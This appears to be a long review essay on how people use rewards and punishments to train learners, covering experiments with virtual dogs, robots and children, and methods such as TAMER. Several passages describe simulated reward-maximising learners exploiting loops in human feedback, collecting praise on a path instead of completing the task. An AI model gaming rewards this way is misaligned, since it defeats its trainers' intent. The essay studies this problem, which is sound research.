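The idea that people have an impatient reward maximiser in mind fits the state trainers less well. If a dog cares only about the next reward and gets the same praise in both directions, it has no reason to walk towards the house. When asked, the participants also said that dogs have some patience. Using the slider's values for scolding and praise, a dog that accepts two scoldings to get four later praises must have a γ of at least about 0.79. But someone can believe this about dogs and still not think beyond the next step while training one. Experiments 1 and 2 are therefore strong evidence against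 the idea that people design their rewards for a patient reward maximiser, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they design them for an impatient one.

### One garden and its visitors

All four experiments took place in the same nine-tile garden, which Ho and colleagues designed so that a teacher who sensibly rewards each good step will create a loop. This helps distinguish the hypotheses, but we can't use it to estimate how often people create such loops in other tasks. For example, the same teacher would create none in a corridor where the dog cannot turn round.

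The participants were online workers who received a dollar or two, plus the bonus in Experiment 2a. They could give biscuits for free and shocks without hurting anyone. A real owner has a limited supply of biscuits and patience, and may reward fewer steps for that reason alone. The researchers did not include these factors in their analysis and left them to future work.

Experiment 1b repeats the main finding of 1a with new people and new scales, which is reassuring, but the same team ran it. The closest later study, *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* (Sarin and Cushman, 2023), shares an author with the original and is not a direct replication. Sarin and Cushman asked 243 online participants to guide a learner to one of 64 objects by rating the learner's choices from "very bad" to "very good". The objects differed in six features, such as shape, colour and pattern. The target was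 worth 100 points and every other object 1 point.

The learner was again a program with preset choices. Its first object had nothing in common with the target, its second had the right shape, and its third had the right shape and colour. The fourth object always had two features right, but which two depended on the version of the learner that a participant had been given. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average ratings were:

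| Fourth choice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Keeps the right shape, adds one new correct feature | −0.27 |
| Keeps the right colour, adds one new correct feature | −0.93 |
| Keeps neither, has two new correct features | −1.32 |

The three objects were equally far from the target and worth the same number of points, so participants must have taken the learner's earlier choices into account in their ratings. Sarin and Cushman think that participants wanted to make sure of what the learner had already understood before moving on to something new. But the ratings would look much the same if participants were scolding the learner for undoing its earlier progress.

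Because the task contained no loops and the researchers assumed that people use feedback to communicate, their results can't confirm that people ignore incentives. But the results make it less likely that a teacher's signal depends only on how good the latest choice is, regardless of what the learner did before.

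## Do teachers adapt when a learner exploits their rewards?

The dogs in Experiments 1 and 2 followed a script, so a participant could leave a loop in her feedback that a learner could exploit, and never see the result. In Experiment 3, Ho and colleagues replaced the scripted dogs with programs that learned from each response, and some of these programs learned not to go home. If teachers mean their rewards as incentives, they should change those rewards when a program starts to exploit them.

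### Six learners

The researchers ran the experiment in three versions, 3a, 3b and 3c, each with 180 new participants divided among six learning programs. The garden had the same nine tiles as before. Training lasted ten game days, and a day ended when the dog entered the house or had taken ten steps. After each step, the participant pressed one of five buttons, which matched the marks on the earlier slider.

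Four of the programs were reward maximisers, two of them *model-free* and two *model-based*. A model-free learner, such as a Q-learning program, has no map of the garden and learns by trial and error, much as an animal forms habits. A model-based learner has a map, remembers the reward for each step and calculates the route that earns the most reward, so a single unexpected reward can change its plans for the whole garden.

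The researchers gave each type either neutral or optimistic starting values. A neutral learner starts with a value of zero for every untried step, so it tends to repeat whatever has already earned it a reward. An optimistic learner starts with high values for untried steps, so it tries them before settling on a behaviour. This takes longer but makes it more likely to find the behaviour that earns the most reward.

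The remaining two programs were action-signalling learners. One began by treating all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely. The other considered only the 398 policies that would be best if each tile were good, bad or neutral.

### Two simulated teachers

To see what was possible in ten days, Ho and colleagues first simulated 1,000 teachers for each combination of learner and teaching strategy. Teachers who set incentives gave a high reward for entering the house from the path and a moderate punishment for entering the flowerbeds or walking back along the path. Teachers who sent signals did the same and also gave a moderate reward for every correct step on the way and a moderate punishment for every other step.

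All six learners eventually learned the task from the incentives. Model-based learners usually learned faster than model-free ones, and neutral learners faster than optimistic ones. Action-signalling learners also succeeded, even though most of their correct steps earned no response. The simulated teachers punished every wrong step from a path tile, so the learner could find the right one by elimination.

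The signals worked reliably only for the action-signalling learners. The neutral model-free learner did noticeably better than the other reward maximisers because it explored little and often stuck with a route that had already earned rewards.

Suppose that a moderate response counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1, and that γ = 0.9. On the tile next to the house, a dog can go in for 1 point. If it first walks the four-step loop through the flowerbeds and then goes in, it gets

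−0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + 0.365 + 0.656 = 1.38

However, if the teacher shocks the dog instead of scolding it for stepping into the flowerbeds, the detour is worth only 0.88, so the dog skips it and goes straight in.

### What people managed to teach

In Experiment 3a, the dogs took a random step one time in five, so even a dog that had learned the task perfectly would walk straight to the house on only about 41% of days (0.8⁴). The researchers counted a day as a success if the dog reached the house in four or six steps.

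Participants taught all six kinds of dog to stay on the path, with no detectable difference between the kinds over the last four days. But only the action-signalling dogs consistently went into the house. The reward maximisers stayed outside and collected their rewards on the path. The difference in success was statistically clear and grew over the ten days.

With human teachers, model-based dogs did worse than model-free dogs, and optimistic dogs did worse than neutral ones. The first result is more telling, because model-based dogs had usually learned faster when simulated teachers used incentives. Dogs that were worse at finding out which actions earned the most reward were more likely to learn the task from people. Ho and colleagues conclude that the participants did not choose their feedback with a reward-maximising learner in mind.

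Experiment 3b repeated 3a without the random steps. Action-signalling dogs now stayed on the path almost perfectly, and the estimated gap in success between them and the reward maximisers was larger. The gap probably grew in part because a looping dog could no longer wander into the house by accident. The loops should also have been easier to recognise, since every step now reflected what the dog had learned and a wrong turn at the door could no longer be a random slip.

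Experiment 3c replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy, also called Alex, who liked to play in the mud. Participants had to teach him to walk to the bathroom along the wooden floor and keep off the white carpet. They could respond with harsh or mild scolding, mild or high praise, or nothing. The learner again took some random steps.

Action-signalling children again learned the whole task more often than reward-maximising children. Model-based children did worse than model-free children, though they improved faster from day to day. Neutral learners no longer had a straightforward advantage over optimistic learners. The rule that better maximisers are harder to train therefore held in all three experiments for model-based learners, but only in the two dog experiments for optimistic learners.

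### Teachers kept rewarding the steps

A participant who realised that the dog was exploiting her rewards could have cut them for the three correct steps before the last one. Ho and colleagues found no sign that participants did this.

| Experiment | Learner | Random steps | Daily fall in reward for a correct step | Rewards for reward maximisers, compared with action-signalling learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
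| 3a | Dog | 20% | About 0.01 | No detectable difference |
| 3b | Dog | None | About 0.03 | Similar overall, slightly higher for steps near the house |
| 3c | Child | 20% | About 0.01 | No detectable difference |

Rewards fell slightly over time for all learners, but no faster for those that exploited them. In 3a, participants gave slightly larger rewards to model-based dogs than to model-free ones, although the model-based dogs were better at exploiting them.

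This analysis covers only rewards. Participants could also have responded with harsher punishments, but that alone would probably not have been enough. They gave about 0.7 points for a correct step on the way. With γ = 0.9, walking the loop and then going in is still worth 1.36 points, even if the step into the flowerbeds earns a shock and the house earns a biscuit. Participants would also have had to give smaller rewards on the way. If they had given only plain praise, worth 0.5, for each of these steps and never a biscuit, going straight in would have been the better choice.

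### Unwilling to change, or unaware of the problem?

Ho and colleagues' explanation is that people keep using feedback to communicate even when it doesn't work. The other possibility is that participants would have changed the incentives had they understood what was going wrong.

Failing to foresee the loop can explain why a participant's feedback contained one on the first day. By the tenth day, she might have watched the dog walk it many times, so she must also have failed to diagnose it. This is plausible, because a dog that turns away at the door and comes back through the flowerbeds might seem confused, forgetful or playful, and a ten-step day has room for only two full rounds of the small loop. If she thinks the dog is confused, the obvious remedy is more praise for the right steps, which makes the loop even more rewarding.

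The slightly larger rewards near the house in Experiment 3b would fit this explanation, but they would also fit a participant who did think in terms of incentives and tried to lure the dog to the door with bigger treats, without noticing that the dog could come back for them again.

The two explanations partly overlap, since a teacher who assumes that the dog reads rewards as signals is likely to misunderstand the loop as a result. But once she understood the loop, we would expect her to change her feedback if she had only misread the dog, and to keep it the same if she insists on telling the dog what is right.

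### Teaching a dog to leave the door

Chuang and colleagues gave people a task in which marking each step as right or wrong is a poor strategy. The garden was a row of four tiles with a door at the right end. Each dog started on the tile next to the door, and participants had 40 steps to teach it to head for the door from every tile. They therefore had to first get the dog away from the door, by punishing it for going in or rewarding it for moving away, and then undo that lesson.

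The researchers asked 791 people to train three dogs each. A "brain scanner" on the screen showed which direction the dog preferred on each tile, how strongly, and what it planned to do. For about half the participants, it also showed how their feedback would change these preferences as they moved the slider. The table gives the share of dogs that learned the task.

| Learner | With live preview | Without live preview |
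|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% |
| Action-signalling, adds up feedback | 30% | 33% |
| Action-signalling, averages feedback | 27% | 26% |

An optimal teacher would succeed every time and need 11 steps on average. Chuang and colleagues prove that a teacher with perfect knowledge of the learner could teach all these dogs equally fast, so they take the differences in the table as evidence of what people assume about a learner. But the proof allows rewards of any size, while the participants' slider stopped at 1. This limit may have made the patient dogs harder to train regardless of what people assumed.

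People did best with dogs that considered only the immediate reward (γ = 0). Their poor results with the action-signalling dogs are surprising after Experiment 3. These dogs were much simpler programs than the ones Ho and colleagues used, and kept a separate score for each step on each tile. Suppose such a dog has earned three biscuits for walking left, worth 1 point each, and now gets a shock worth −1. The dog that adds up its feedback gives the step a score of 2, and the dog that averages it gives 0.5, so both still favour walking left. The Q-learners had a learning rate of 0.9, so the newest information made up nine-tenths of each new estimate. For the dog with γ = 0, the value of walking left drops from 0.999 to −0.80, so it stops favouring that step after a single shock.

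A dog that forgets quickly is useful to a teacher who has to reverse her own lessons, but may be less so in Fido's garden, where a correct step stays correct. Chuang and colleagues suggest that people expect a learner that is predictable and easy to control from one moment to the next, but the task favours such a learner. They also gave all the Q-learners the same learning rate, so the evidence for fast learning comes mainly from comparing the dog with γ = 0 to the two action-signalling dogs.

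The experiment shows that people can adapt. An owner who rewarded every step towards the door would usually have kept the dog beside the door, so many of the successful participants must have rewarded wrong steps or punished right ones for a while. The researchers also shuffled the order of each participant's feedback for a given step on a given tile, and none of the simulated dogs that received the shuffled feedback learned the task. People had changed their feedback at the right times, which counts against the view that they insist on using rewards only to mark correct steps.

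Participants trained fewer than a quarter of the most patient dogs, even though the instructions told them what the dog had to learn on every tile and the scanner turned a tile green as soon as the dog had learned it. The live preview didn't raise the success rate, though it slightly reduced the number of steps that successful participants needed. The scanner showed participants that the dog wanted to go left, for example, but not that this was because of the biscuits it expected further on.

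### What observers think a robot is learning

If people misdiagnose a looping dog, it would help to know what they usually think a learning program is doing. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked people this in *Can You See How I Learn?*. They interviewed nine people, then showed 34 online participants videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One robot learned to clean a room without breaking vases, and the other to push a box of medicine across a table. Participants wrote down what they thought each robot wanted and knew, and how they thought it made decisions and learned.

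Many of the participants' 816 answers described the robot as working much as a person would, such as by remembering where the vases were or by dividing the room into quarters and exploring them in turn. Some participants said that it learned from positive and negative feedback, but only eight answers explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning, even though the participants had received an introduction to reinforcement learning and a description of what earned each robot a reward.

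Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, reexamined the same answers and found that observers repeatedly misjudged the robot's learning. Some mistook exploration for aimlessness and wrote that the robot wasn't learning. Others overlooked gradual improvement, or thought the robot had fixated on one part of the task and was neglecting the rest. The examples show that people make these mistakes but not how often. On average, participants' ratings of the robots' progress rose as the robots improved.

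Someone who thinks this way could easily conclude that a dog that stays outside hasn't learned the last step, when it has learned very well where the rewards are. Neither study tested this, because the participants only watched and neither robot was exploiting rewards that a person had given it.

The same 34 people also described how they would help the robots, and *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) sorts their 204 answers by method. Some people would have given rewards and punishments, but others wanted to correct a movement, demonstrate the task, give the robot a map or leave it alone. One suggestion was "Give it a goal". Ho and colleagues' participants had only five buttons, so if they thought the dog didn't know it was supposed to enter the house, they couldn't tell it. Praising its steps towards the door may have been the closest they could get.

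*Teaching is a Process* also argues that people who teach a live learner distort their natural way of teaching to make up for the learner's flaws. Experiment 3 provides little support for this, at least for rewards, but Chuang and colleagues' experiment provides rather more.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Ho and colleagues suggest looking for situations that prompt people to treat the learner as a reward maximiser. The simplest way to prompt this would be to tell people that the learner is one. Researchers could repeat Experiment 3b with model-based dogs and tell half the participants that the dog will repeat whatever earns it the most reward. These participants would also see how many points the dog gets for the loop and for going in.

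If the original participants merely misunderstood the dog, the informed group should cut the rewards on the path or increase the punishments until the dog goes in. If people are determined to use rewards as signals, both groups should keep praising each correct step. The researchers could also ask everyone to predict the dog's next step before it moves. If a participant correctly predicts another round of the loop and still gives a biscuit for each good step, a failure to anticipate the loop can't explain the rewards.

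The informed group might understand the problem but still be unable to solve it, as probably happened to many people with Chuang and colleagues' patient dogs. To check this, the researchers could show participants two complete sets of rewards, one with a profitable loop and one without, and ask which they would use for the next dog. Participants could then show that they recognise good incentives without having to invent them.

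Another version would address the belief that the dog is confused. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) describes a program that learns a card-sorting task and looks for signs that its teacher is wrong about what it knows. When it finds them, it states what it has understood and what it is still unsure about. The dog could likewise show that it knows the way to the house and then walk the loop again. If participants then rewarded it less on the path, this would suggest they had been praising it because they thought it still needed to learn the way.

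## How people understand the rewards and punishments they receive

Fido and the other learners were all scripts or programs, so the experiments with them can't show how a living learner understands a reward.

In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues argue that people learn differently from rewards given by another person than from things like honey and bee stings, and that they are right to. The person who gives the reward often knows something the learner doesn't. A mother may know that avocados are good for her son, although he doesn't like them yet, and she can choose her rewards to teach him this. Her son can therefore learn more from a reward by thinking about why she gave it.

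The authors' main example is a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys and scolds her for hoarding them. She could take his praise in three ways:

| What she takes the praise to be | What she learns | What she does once he stops |
|---|---|---|
| A treat | Sharing earns praise | Gradually stops sharing |
| Advice | Sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends | Keeps sharing, unless it turns out to lead nowhere |
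| A lesson in what is worth wanting | Sharing is good in itself | Keeps sharing because she enjoys it |

A learner who takes praise as a treat will gradually unlearn the lesson when the praise stops, because silence counts as a reward of 0. Suppose a girl values sharing at 1, and each time she shares, she moves that value a tenth of the way towards the reward she gets. After ten times without praise, the value has dropped to about 0.35. If she takes praise as advice instead, she learns nothing new from silence, and the value stays at 1. This is true only if she doesn't expect a comment every time. If her father had always praised her for sharing, she could reasonably take his sudden silence as a change of mind.

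Advice can also cover actions the learner hasn't tried. Ho and colleagues imagine a toddler who climbs on a chair to reach something shiny on the kitchen counter. It is a butcher's knife, and his mother scolds him while he is still on the chair. If he understands why, he also learns not to climb on the counter or touch the shiny thing, because all three steps belong to one plan. He has no reason to avoid the fridge, although it was just as close when she scolded him.

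To learn this way, people have to recognise which rewards and punishments are meant as feedback. When classmates laugh at a boy for passing gas, for example, they are usually not trying to teach him anything. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested this ability with rewards and punishments. Most of their evidence comes from studies of imitation, in which children copy an adult's actions more exactly if the adult has signalled that she is teaching them.

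### Punishments that do no harm

Suppose a mother takes away a toy that her son stopped playing with months ago. He loses nothing he cares about, but he can tell she is displeased. If punishment works only through the harm it does, this one should have no effect.

Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect harmless punishments that get a message across to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations prefer them. In two further experiments, participants readily looked for the message in a punishment, and they expected its recipient to learn more when the message was easy to work out.

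These results count against the simplest incentive theory, in which each punishment works because it is itself unpleasant. They are less of a problem for a theory that includes foresight. The boy may behave better because he expects that next time he will lose a toy he does play with, and a patient reward maximiser would do the same. The results are also about what people expect punishment to do, and people could be wrong about that, much as the dog trainers were wrong about what their praise would teach a reward maximiser.

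A mild punishment may be better when it isn't clear whether someone has done anything wrong. Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) point out that a severe punishment could then seem disproportionate and therefore unfair. If punishment is mainly a way to communicate, a mild one can still express disapproval.

People may misunderstand why they are being rewarded or punished. A judge might order a vandal to scrub the wall he sprayed because she wants him to repair the damage, but he may think she wants to humiliate him. *Undoing harm* (Mott and Solomon, 2025) distinguishes punishments that seek to undo a harmful action from those that seek to hurt the person. Participants thought that someone who received the first kind was more likely to change for the better. When the recipient was mistaken about which kind he had received, participants based their predictions on what he believed, not on what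 the punisher intended or had actually done.

### What a punishment reveals about the punisher

A father may scold a child because the child did something wrong, or because he is tired or prefers the other child. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) studied how people choose between such explanations. They invented societies in which, for example, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and takes away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated how wrong daxing was and how just, biased and selfish Paji was, before and after learning what he did. Nobody has an opinion about daxing in advance, so the researchers could decide what participants believed at the start.

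In the researchers' model, observers assume that an authority weighs three things: the consequences for itself, the harm to the person it punishes, and how well the punishment fits the offence. Observers then work backwards from the authority's choice:

P(wrongness, motives | response) ∝ P(response | wrongness, motives) × P(wrongness, motives)

This is the calculation of the action-signalling learner, except that the observer is also uncertain about the teacher. To see what difference this makes, suppose that a fair authority punishes wrong acts nine times in ten and harmless ones one time in ten, while an unfair authority punishes six times in ten whatever the act. An observer who starts at 50% on the open question ends up here after one punishment:

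| What she is sure of | What she is unsure of | Her belief after the punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Paji is fair | Whether daxing is wrong | 90% that it is wrong |
| Paji is unfair | Whether daxing is wrong | 50% that it is wrong |
| Daxing is wrong | Whether Paji is fair | 60% that he is fair |
| Daxing is harmless | Whether Paji is fair | 14% that he is fair |

The 358 participants in the first study followed this pattern. If they knew the authority cared about justice, a punishment made them think the act was worse, and a harsh punishment had a larger effect than a mild one. Radkani and colleagues write that punishment failed to communicate wrongness when the authority did not care much about justice, but their estimates suggest the effect shrank by only a little under half. Participants who already thought the act was harmless mainly changed their minds about the authority, whom they now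 saw as less just and more biased.

In a second study with 535 participants, people learned more about an act when the authority who punished it was the offender's ally rather than a competitor. The difference was clear when participants knew nothing about the authority's sense of justice, and borderline when they knew the authority was just. By the same logic, a child should learn more about what they did from a doting grandmother's scolding than from a jealous brother's.

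People can still disagree about a rule after repeatedly seeing the same punishment. In the last study, participants watched an authority punish daxing harshly on four days in a row. One group thought from the start that daxing was wrong, and another had no opinion but trusted the authority. After four days, the two groups' average ratings of how wrong it was differed by only 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. A third group, which had started out believing that daxing was harmless, still differed from the first by 2 points. The first and third groups now also disagreed by about 1.7 points over whether the authority was just.

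If a learner is sure he has done nothing wrong, repeated punishment may teach him mostly about the teacher. The teacher may well anticipate this. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* describes punishers who consider what observers will conclude about the punishers' values and motives. For example, a father who scolds his son in a supermarket may partly be addressing the other shoppers.

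*Crime because punishment*, a law review article, reports four experiments with 890 people and likewise concludes that people take punishment as a sign that an act was harmful. But both this work and that of Radkani and colleagues tested how people interpret the punishment of others. People might reason less calmly about punishment they have just received themselves.

### Praise for an easy task

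Praise can also unintentionally suggest that a teacher has a low opinion of a pupil's ability. Suppose two pupils solve the same easy sum, and the teacher says "Very good!" to one and just "Correct" to the other. In *The Informational Value of Evaluative Behavior* (1979), the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and colleagues found that adults who read about such cases tended to think the teacher considered the praised pupil less able. After a failure, by contrast, the criticised pupil seemed more able than the one who got a neutral response. Psychologists call this the paradoxical effect of praise and criticism.

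Meyer's explanation is that people expect teachers to praise effort and criticise a lack of it. If two pupils get the same result, the one who had to try harder is probably less able. A teacher would criticise a pupil for failing only if she thought he could have succeeded.

The effect also makes sense if praise is a comment on improvement. Suppose a teacher's feedback is the pupil's score minus the score she expected, and two pupils both get 8 out of 10. If one gets feedback of 3 and the other gets 0, she must have expected 5 from the first and 8 from the second. A pupil who understands praise this way will learn from it that he has done well and that the teacher hadn't expected him to.

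Praise doesn't always make a pupil think the teacher has a low opinion of his ability. For that to happen, he has to believe that she knows how able he is, and it helps if he can compare her response to him with her response to someone else. Later research found that young children usually think the praised pupil is the cleverer one. They seem to know that praise means something good before they start to wonder why the teacher thought it necessary.

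### Controlling and informational rewards

Motivation researchers Edward Deci and Richard Ryan distinguish between a reward's *informational* aspect, which is feedback on how well people are doing, and its *controlling* aspect, which is pressure to behave in a certain way. "You did that well" is mostly informational, while "You did that well, just as you should" is more controlling. In their theory, a reward increases people's interest in an activity when the informational aspect dominates and reduces it when the controlling aspect does.

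In the usual experiment, researchers reward people for something they already enjoy, such as solving puzzles, and then leave them alone with it to see if they carry on. In 1999, Deci, Koestner and Ryan published a review combining 128 such experiments. On average, people who had expected a prize or payment for the activity spent less of their free time on it afterwards, and people who had received praise spent more. Other psychologists, including Judy Cameron and David Pierce, have disputed how general the harmful effect is.

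The harmful effect would be odd in a reward maximiser. Suppose a girl gets 2 points of pleasure from drawing and her parents add 3 points in stickers. Drawing is then worth 5, and when the stickers stop, it should be worth 2 again, so she has no reason to draw less than she did before. But if she asks herself why her parents are giving her stickers, she may conclude that drawing must be a chore. Another explanation is that 2 points feel disappointing after 5, which doesn't require her to think about her parents at all.

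Ho and colleagues consider these findings compatible with their own theory, because the findings concern activities that people already enjoyed. A child who likes drawing doesn't need a sticker to learn that it is worth doing, but a child who has never tried avocado might need one to learn that it is worth eating.

### Do people learn from praise as they learn from points?

Dozens of laboratory and field studies that Ho and colleagues cite show that people can change each other's behaviour with rewards and punishments. We would expect this whether the recipients want the reward or understand the message it conveys.

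Brain imaging gives more specific evidence that praise works like other rewards, since similar brain regions process social rewards, such as a smile, and material ones, such as money. *Social and non-social feedback stimuli lead to comparable levels of reward learning* (Sailer, Wurm and Pfabigan, 2023) reports that people learned about equally well from both in an online task. But as with the two levers, someone who wants more smiles and someone who takes a smile to mean "correct" would make the same choices in such a task.

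The overlap in the brain is also weaker evidence than it seems, because much the same activity occurs when people get something of no value. In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, by Molinaro and Collins, participants had to learn which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. In some rounds, they got a point for each correct answer. In others, they saw one of two abstract images after each answer, and the researchers had told them which image was the goal.

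| | Correct with points | Correct with goal images |
|---|---|---|
| New images on every trial (90 people) | 79% | 65% |
| Same images throughout (93 people) | 79% | 76% |

Someone who guessed would be right 33% of the time, so people learned from images that had meant nothing to them a moment before. An earlier brain study by McDougle and colleagues, which Molinaro and Collins set out to extend, had found similar reward signals for goal images and for points. The brain regions that produce these signals therefore seem to respond to whatever counts as success at the moment. They may respond to praise because it is pleasant or because it means "you got it right", and we can't tell which from a scan that shows activity there.

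Still, participants learned better from points and said that points felt more rewarding. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) attribute much of the difference to working memory, the limited store for what people are currently thinking about. People learned less well when a round included more goal images. They did better when a simple rule identified all the goals, such as "the purple ones", than when they had to consider shape, colour and filling together. This may be one reason candy is a good way to tell a child that he is right. He recognises at once that it is something good, so he can use his working memory to keep track of what he did to get it.

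Anne Collins has also questioned whether people use reinforcement learning in such tasks at all. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning* (2025), she reanalysed seven data sets and found that the best explanation combined working memory, which quickly stores the right answers, with a slower habit of repeating whatever one did before in the same situation, whether or not it was rewarded. Neither works like a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If she is right, a reward maximiser is a poor model even of someone collecting points from a computer, and we can't assume that people learn from honey by reinforcement and from praise by some other method. But remembering six pictures and three keys is fairly easy, and people may learn differently in tasks where memory helps less.

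The test that separated the simulated dogs would also work with people. Researchers could put a person in Fido's place, reward each good step and leave a loop that yields a net reward on every lap. If the rewards were worth money, many people would reasonably keep circling. The test is more interesting when the person hears only "good" and "bad" and has to decide what the task is. Whether they walk into the house or circle for another "good" would then show whether they took the words as directions or as a prize.

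### Children and dogs

Children often keep doing what adults have taught them after the rewards stop. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues describe, children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, they still ate more of it than children who had only been offered it. In another, boys aged 8 to 11 learned through praise or scolding whether to donate their winnings to another child, and two weeks later they still acted on what they had learned.

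Ho and colleagues take this as evidence that children adopt what their teachers value, but there are simpler explanations. The stickers may have got the children to taste the vegetable more often, and people tend to get used to tastes. Or the vegetable may have become pleasant because a sticker always followed it. *On the origin of the reward function* describes this process, conditioned reinforcement, as one of two basic ways neutral things become desirable. The other is to work out another person's goal and adopt it, which is closer to what Ho and colleagues have in mind. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare stickers given by an adult who clearly means to teach with stickers dispensed by a machine at the same moments.

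In home studies, four- and five-year-olds often followed their mothers' rules when alone, for instance by putting toys away, while two- and three-year-olds did this much less often. Children whose mothers gave mild and infrequent feedback were more likely to adopt the rules. Ho and colleagues see this as a sign that children treat such feedback as communication, but mothers of easy-going children may have less reason to scold them.

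Researchers know much less about whether animals take rewards as messages. Macaque mothers pucker their lips at their infants, apparently to encourage them to walk, but the encouraged infants walked significantly more in only one of the twelve weeks observed. This could mean that macaques can't read such signals, or just that their mothers seldom need to send them.

Dogs have lived with people for thousands of years and may be a special case. In *Dogs Distinguish Human Intentional and Unintentional Action* (2021), Schünemann and colleagues had an experimenter pass treats to dogs through a gap in a screen. The dogs waited longer before walking around the screen to get a treat when she withheld it on purpose than when she dropped it or couldn't pass it because the gap was blocked. So dogs seem to notice something about why they aren't getting a reward, although this doesn't show that they take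 a treat as a comment on what they did.

Praise on its own appears to mean little to dogs. Feuerbacher and Wynne, in *Shut Up and Pet Me!* (2015), found that dogs stayed close to a person who petted them but showed hardly more interest in a person who praised them than in one who ignored them. Many owners say "Good dog!" as they hand over a biscuit, so their dogs may learn that the words predict a biscuit. A dog trained like this would respond to praise much as a reward maximiser would, even if its owner meant the words as a message.

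## Treating reward as a judgement of the latest action

The simplest way to let people train a program is to give them control of the reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Several early systems did this, and they worked well enough to show where people's feedback differs from the reward the algorithm was designed for.

### A chat program and a kitchen robot

Cobot was a program that interacted with users of LambdaMOO, a text-only online world. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as bringing up sports, introducing two users or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it with a typed command, and it also counted a hug as a weaker reward and a spanking as a weaker punishment. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe its training from May to October 2000, when it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 responses from 254 users. At most about one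 action in twenty therefore got a response.

Researchers usually judge whether a reinforcement learning program is improving by whether its average reward goes up. Cobot's average reward went down, even though it was learning what some users liked. Its most dedicated trainer, User M, responded to 594 actions and clearly preferred "roll calls", a word game in which users join in if they agree with a statement. Cobot's policy for User M came to choose a roll call 99% of the time, while User M gave less and less feedback. Isbell and colleagues think that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot, though some users may also have become bored with it. Rewards for the virtual dog in Ho and colleagues' second experiment declined in much the same way.

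In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie was a Q-learner with γ = 0.75. Participants used the mouse to send her any reward between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about that object. All but one participant succeeded.

The instructions described these messages as feedback, but many participants used them to suggest what Sophie should do next. If Sophie is facing a shelf with an empty bowl that she hasn't yet done anything useful with, a reward for the bowl can only mean something like "pick this up". Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such rewards for the bowl or the baking tray. The algorithm ignored which object they had clicked on and treated the reward as feedback on Sophie's latest action. If she had just put down the spoon, she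 became more likely to do so again. In a follow-up, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the program so that people could guide Sophie's next action, and found that she learned significantly better on several measures.

Unlike Cobot's users, Sophie's trainers gave more feedback per action as training went on. In interviews, they said they had realised that their feedback was helping. They also stopped training when they thought Sophie was ready, so perhaps few of them reached the point where, like User M, they had nothing left to correct.

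### More praise than punishment

About 70% of the rewards Sophie received were positive. Most participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when she was still getting most things wrong.

Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same tendency among 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or drive a car up a hill. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs never learned to clear even ten lines a game, but their trainers gave them more reward than punishment.

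Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may want to encourage the learner, or may stop punishing it because punishment seems to have no effect. A Q-learner often doesn't react immediately to punishment, so it can seem to be ignoring its trainer. If this second explanation is right, we would expect people to punish more when punishment works better than reward. Knox and Stone's later experiments give some support to this prediction.

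### How TAMER works

In 2009, Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, a method in which the program learns to predict how its trainer would respond to each action. It then takes the action with the best predicted response, rather than trying to accumulate reward.

TAMER first has to work out which action the trainer is responding to. People need a moment to react, and by then the program may already be doing something else. TAMER therefore divides each response among recent actions according to how long people usually take. In one experiment, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds. Suppose Fido's owner presses the reward button 0.25 seconds after Fido starts a new step. If the delay was longer than 0.25 seconds, the owner was responding to the previous step. Delays of 0.25 to 0.4 seconds make up 60% of the range, so the previous step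 gets 0.6 points and the new one gets 0.4.

The program then uses these points to update a model, H(s, a), which predicts the feedback for action a in state s. If it keeps a separate prediction for each step on each tile, the update can be as simple as

new H = old H + 0.2 × (feedback − old H)

After one reward of 1, a prediction that started at 0 rises to 0.2, and after three it is about 0.49. The latest feedback always counts for a fifth of the new prediction, so the model can follow a trainer whose standards change. In larger tasks, the designer uses a model that applies feedback from one state to similar states, so the trainer doesn't have to comment on every action in every state.

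Finally, the program looks up H(s, a) for each available action and picks the one with the highest value. This is the same as reinforcement learning with γ = 0.

The designer also has to decide how the program should treat silence from the trainer. In Knox and Stone's experiments on a grid, the program updated its model after every step and counted silence as 0. If his owner stopped rewarding a step, Fido's prediction for it would gradually fall toward 0, but he would still take that step as long as no other step from the same tile had a higher prediction.

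### Fido at the door

Suppose that Fido's owner again gives 1 point for each right step and takes away 1 for each wrong one, and that he has learned to predict this feedback perfectly. On the tile next to the house, he has three options:

| Step | Predicted feedback | Highest return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Into the house | +1 | 1.00 |
| Down into the flowerbeds | −1 | 4.18 |
| Back along the path | −1 | 3.29 |

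With TAMER, Fido compares the numbers in the middle column and goes in. A reward maximiser uses the same predictions of the owner's feedback but compares the numbers in the right-hand column, so it walks into the flowerbeds.

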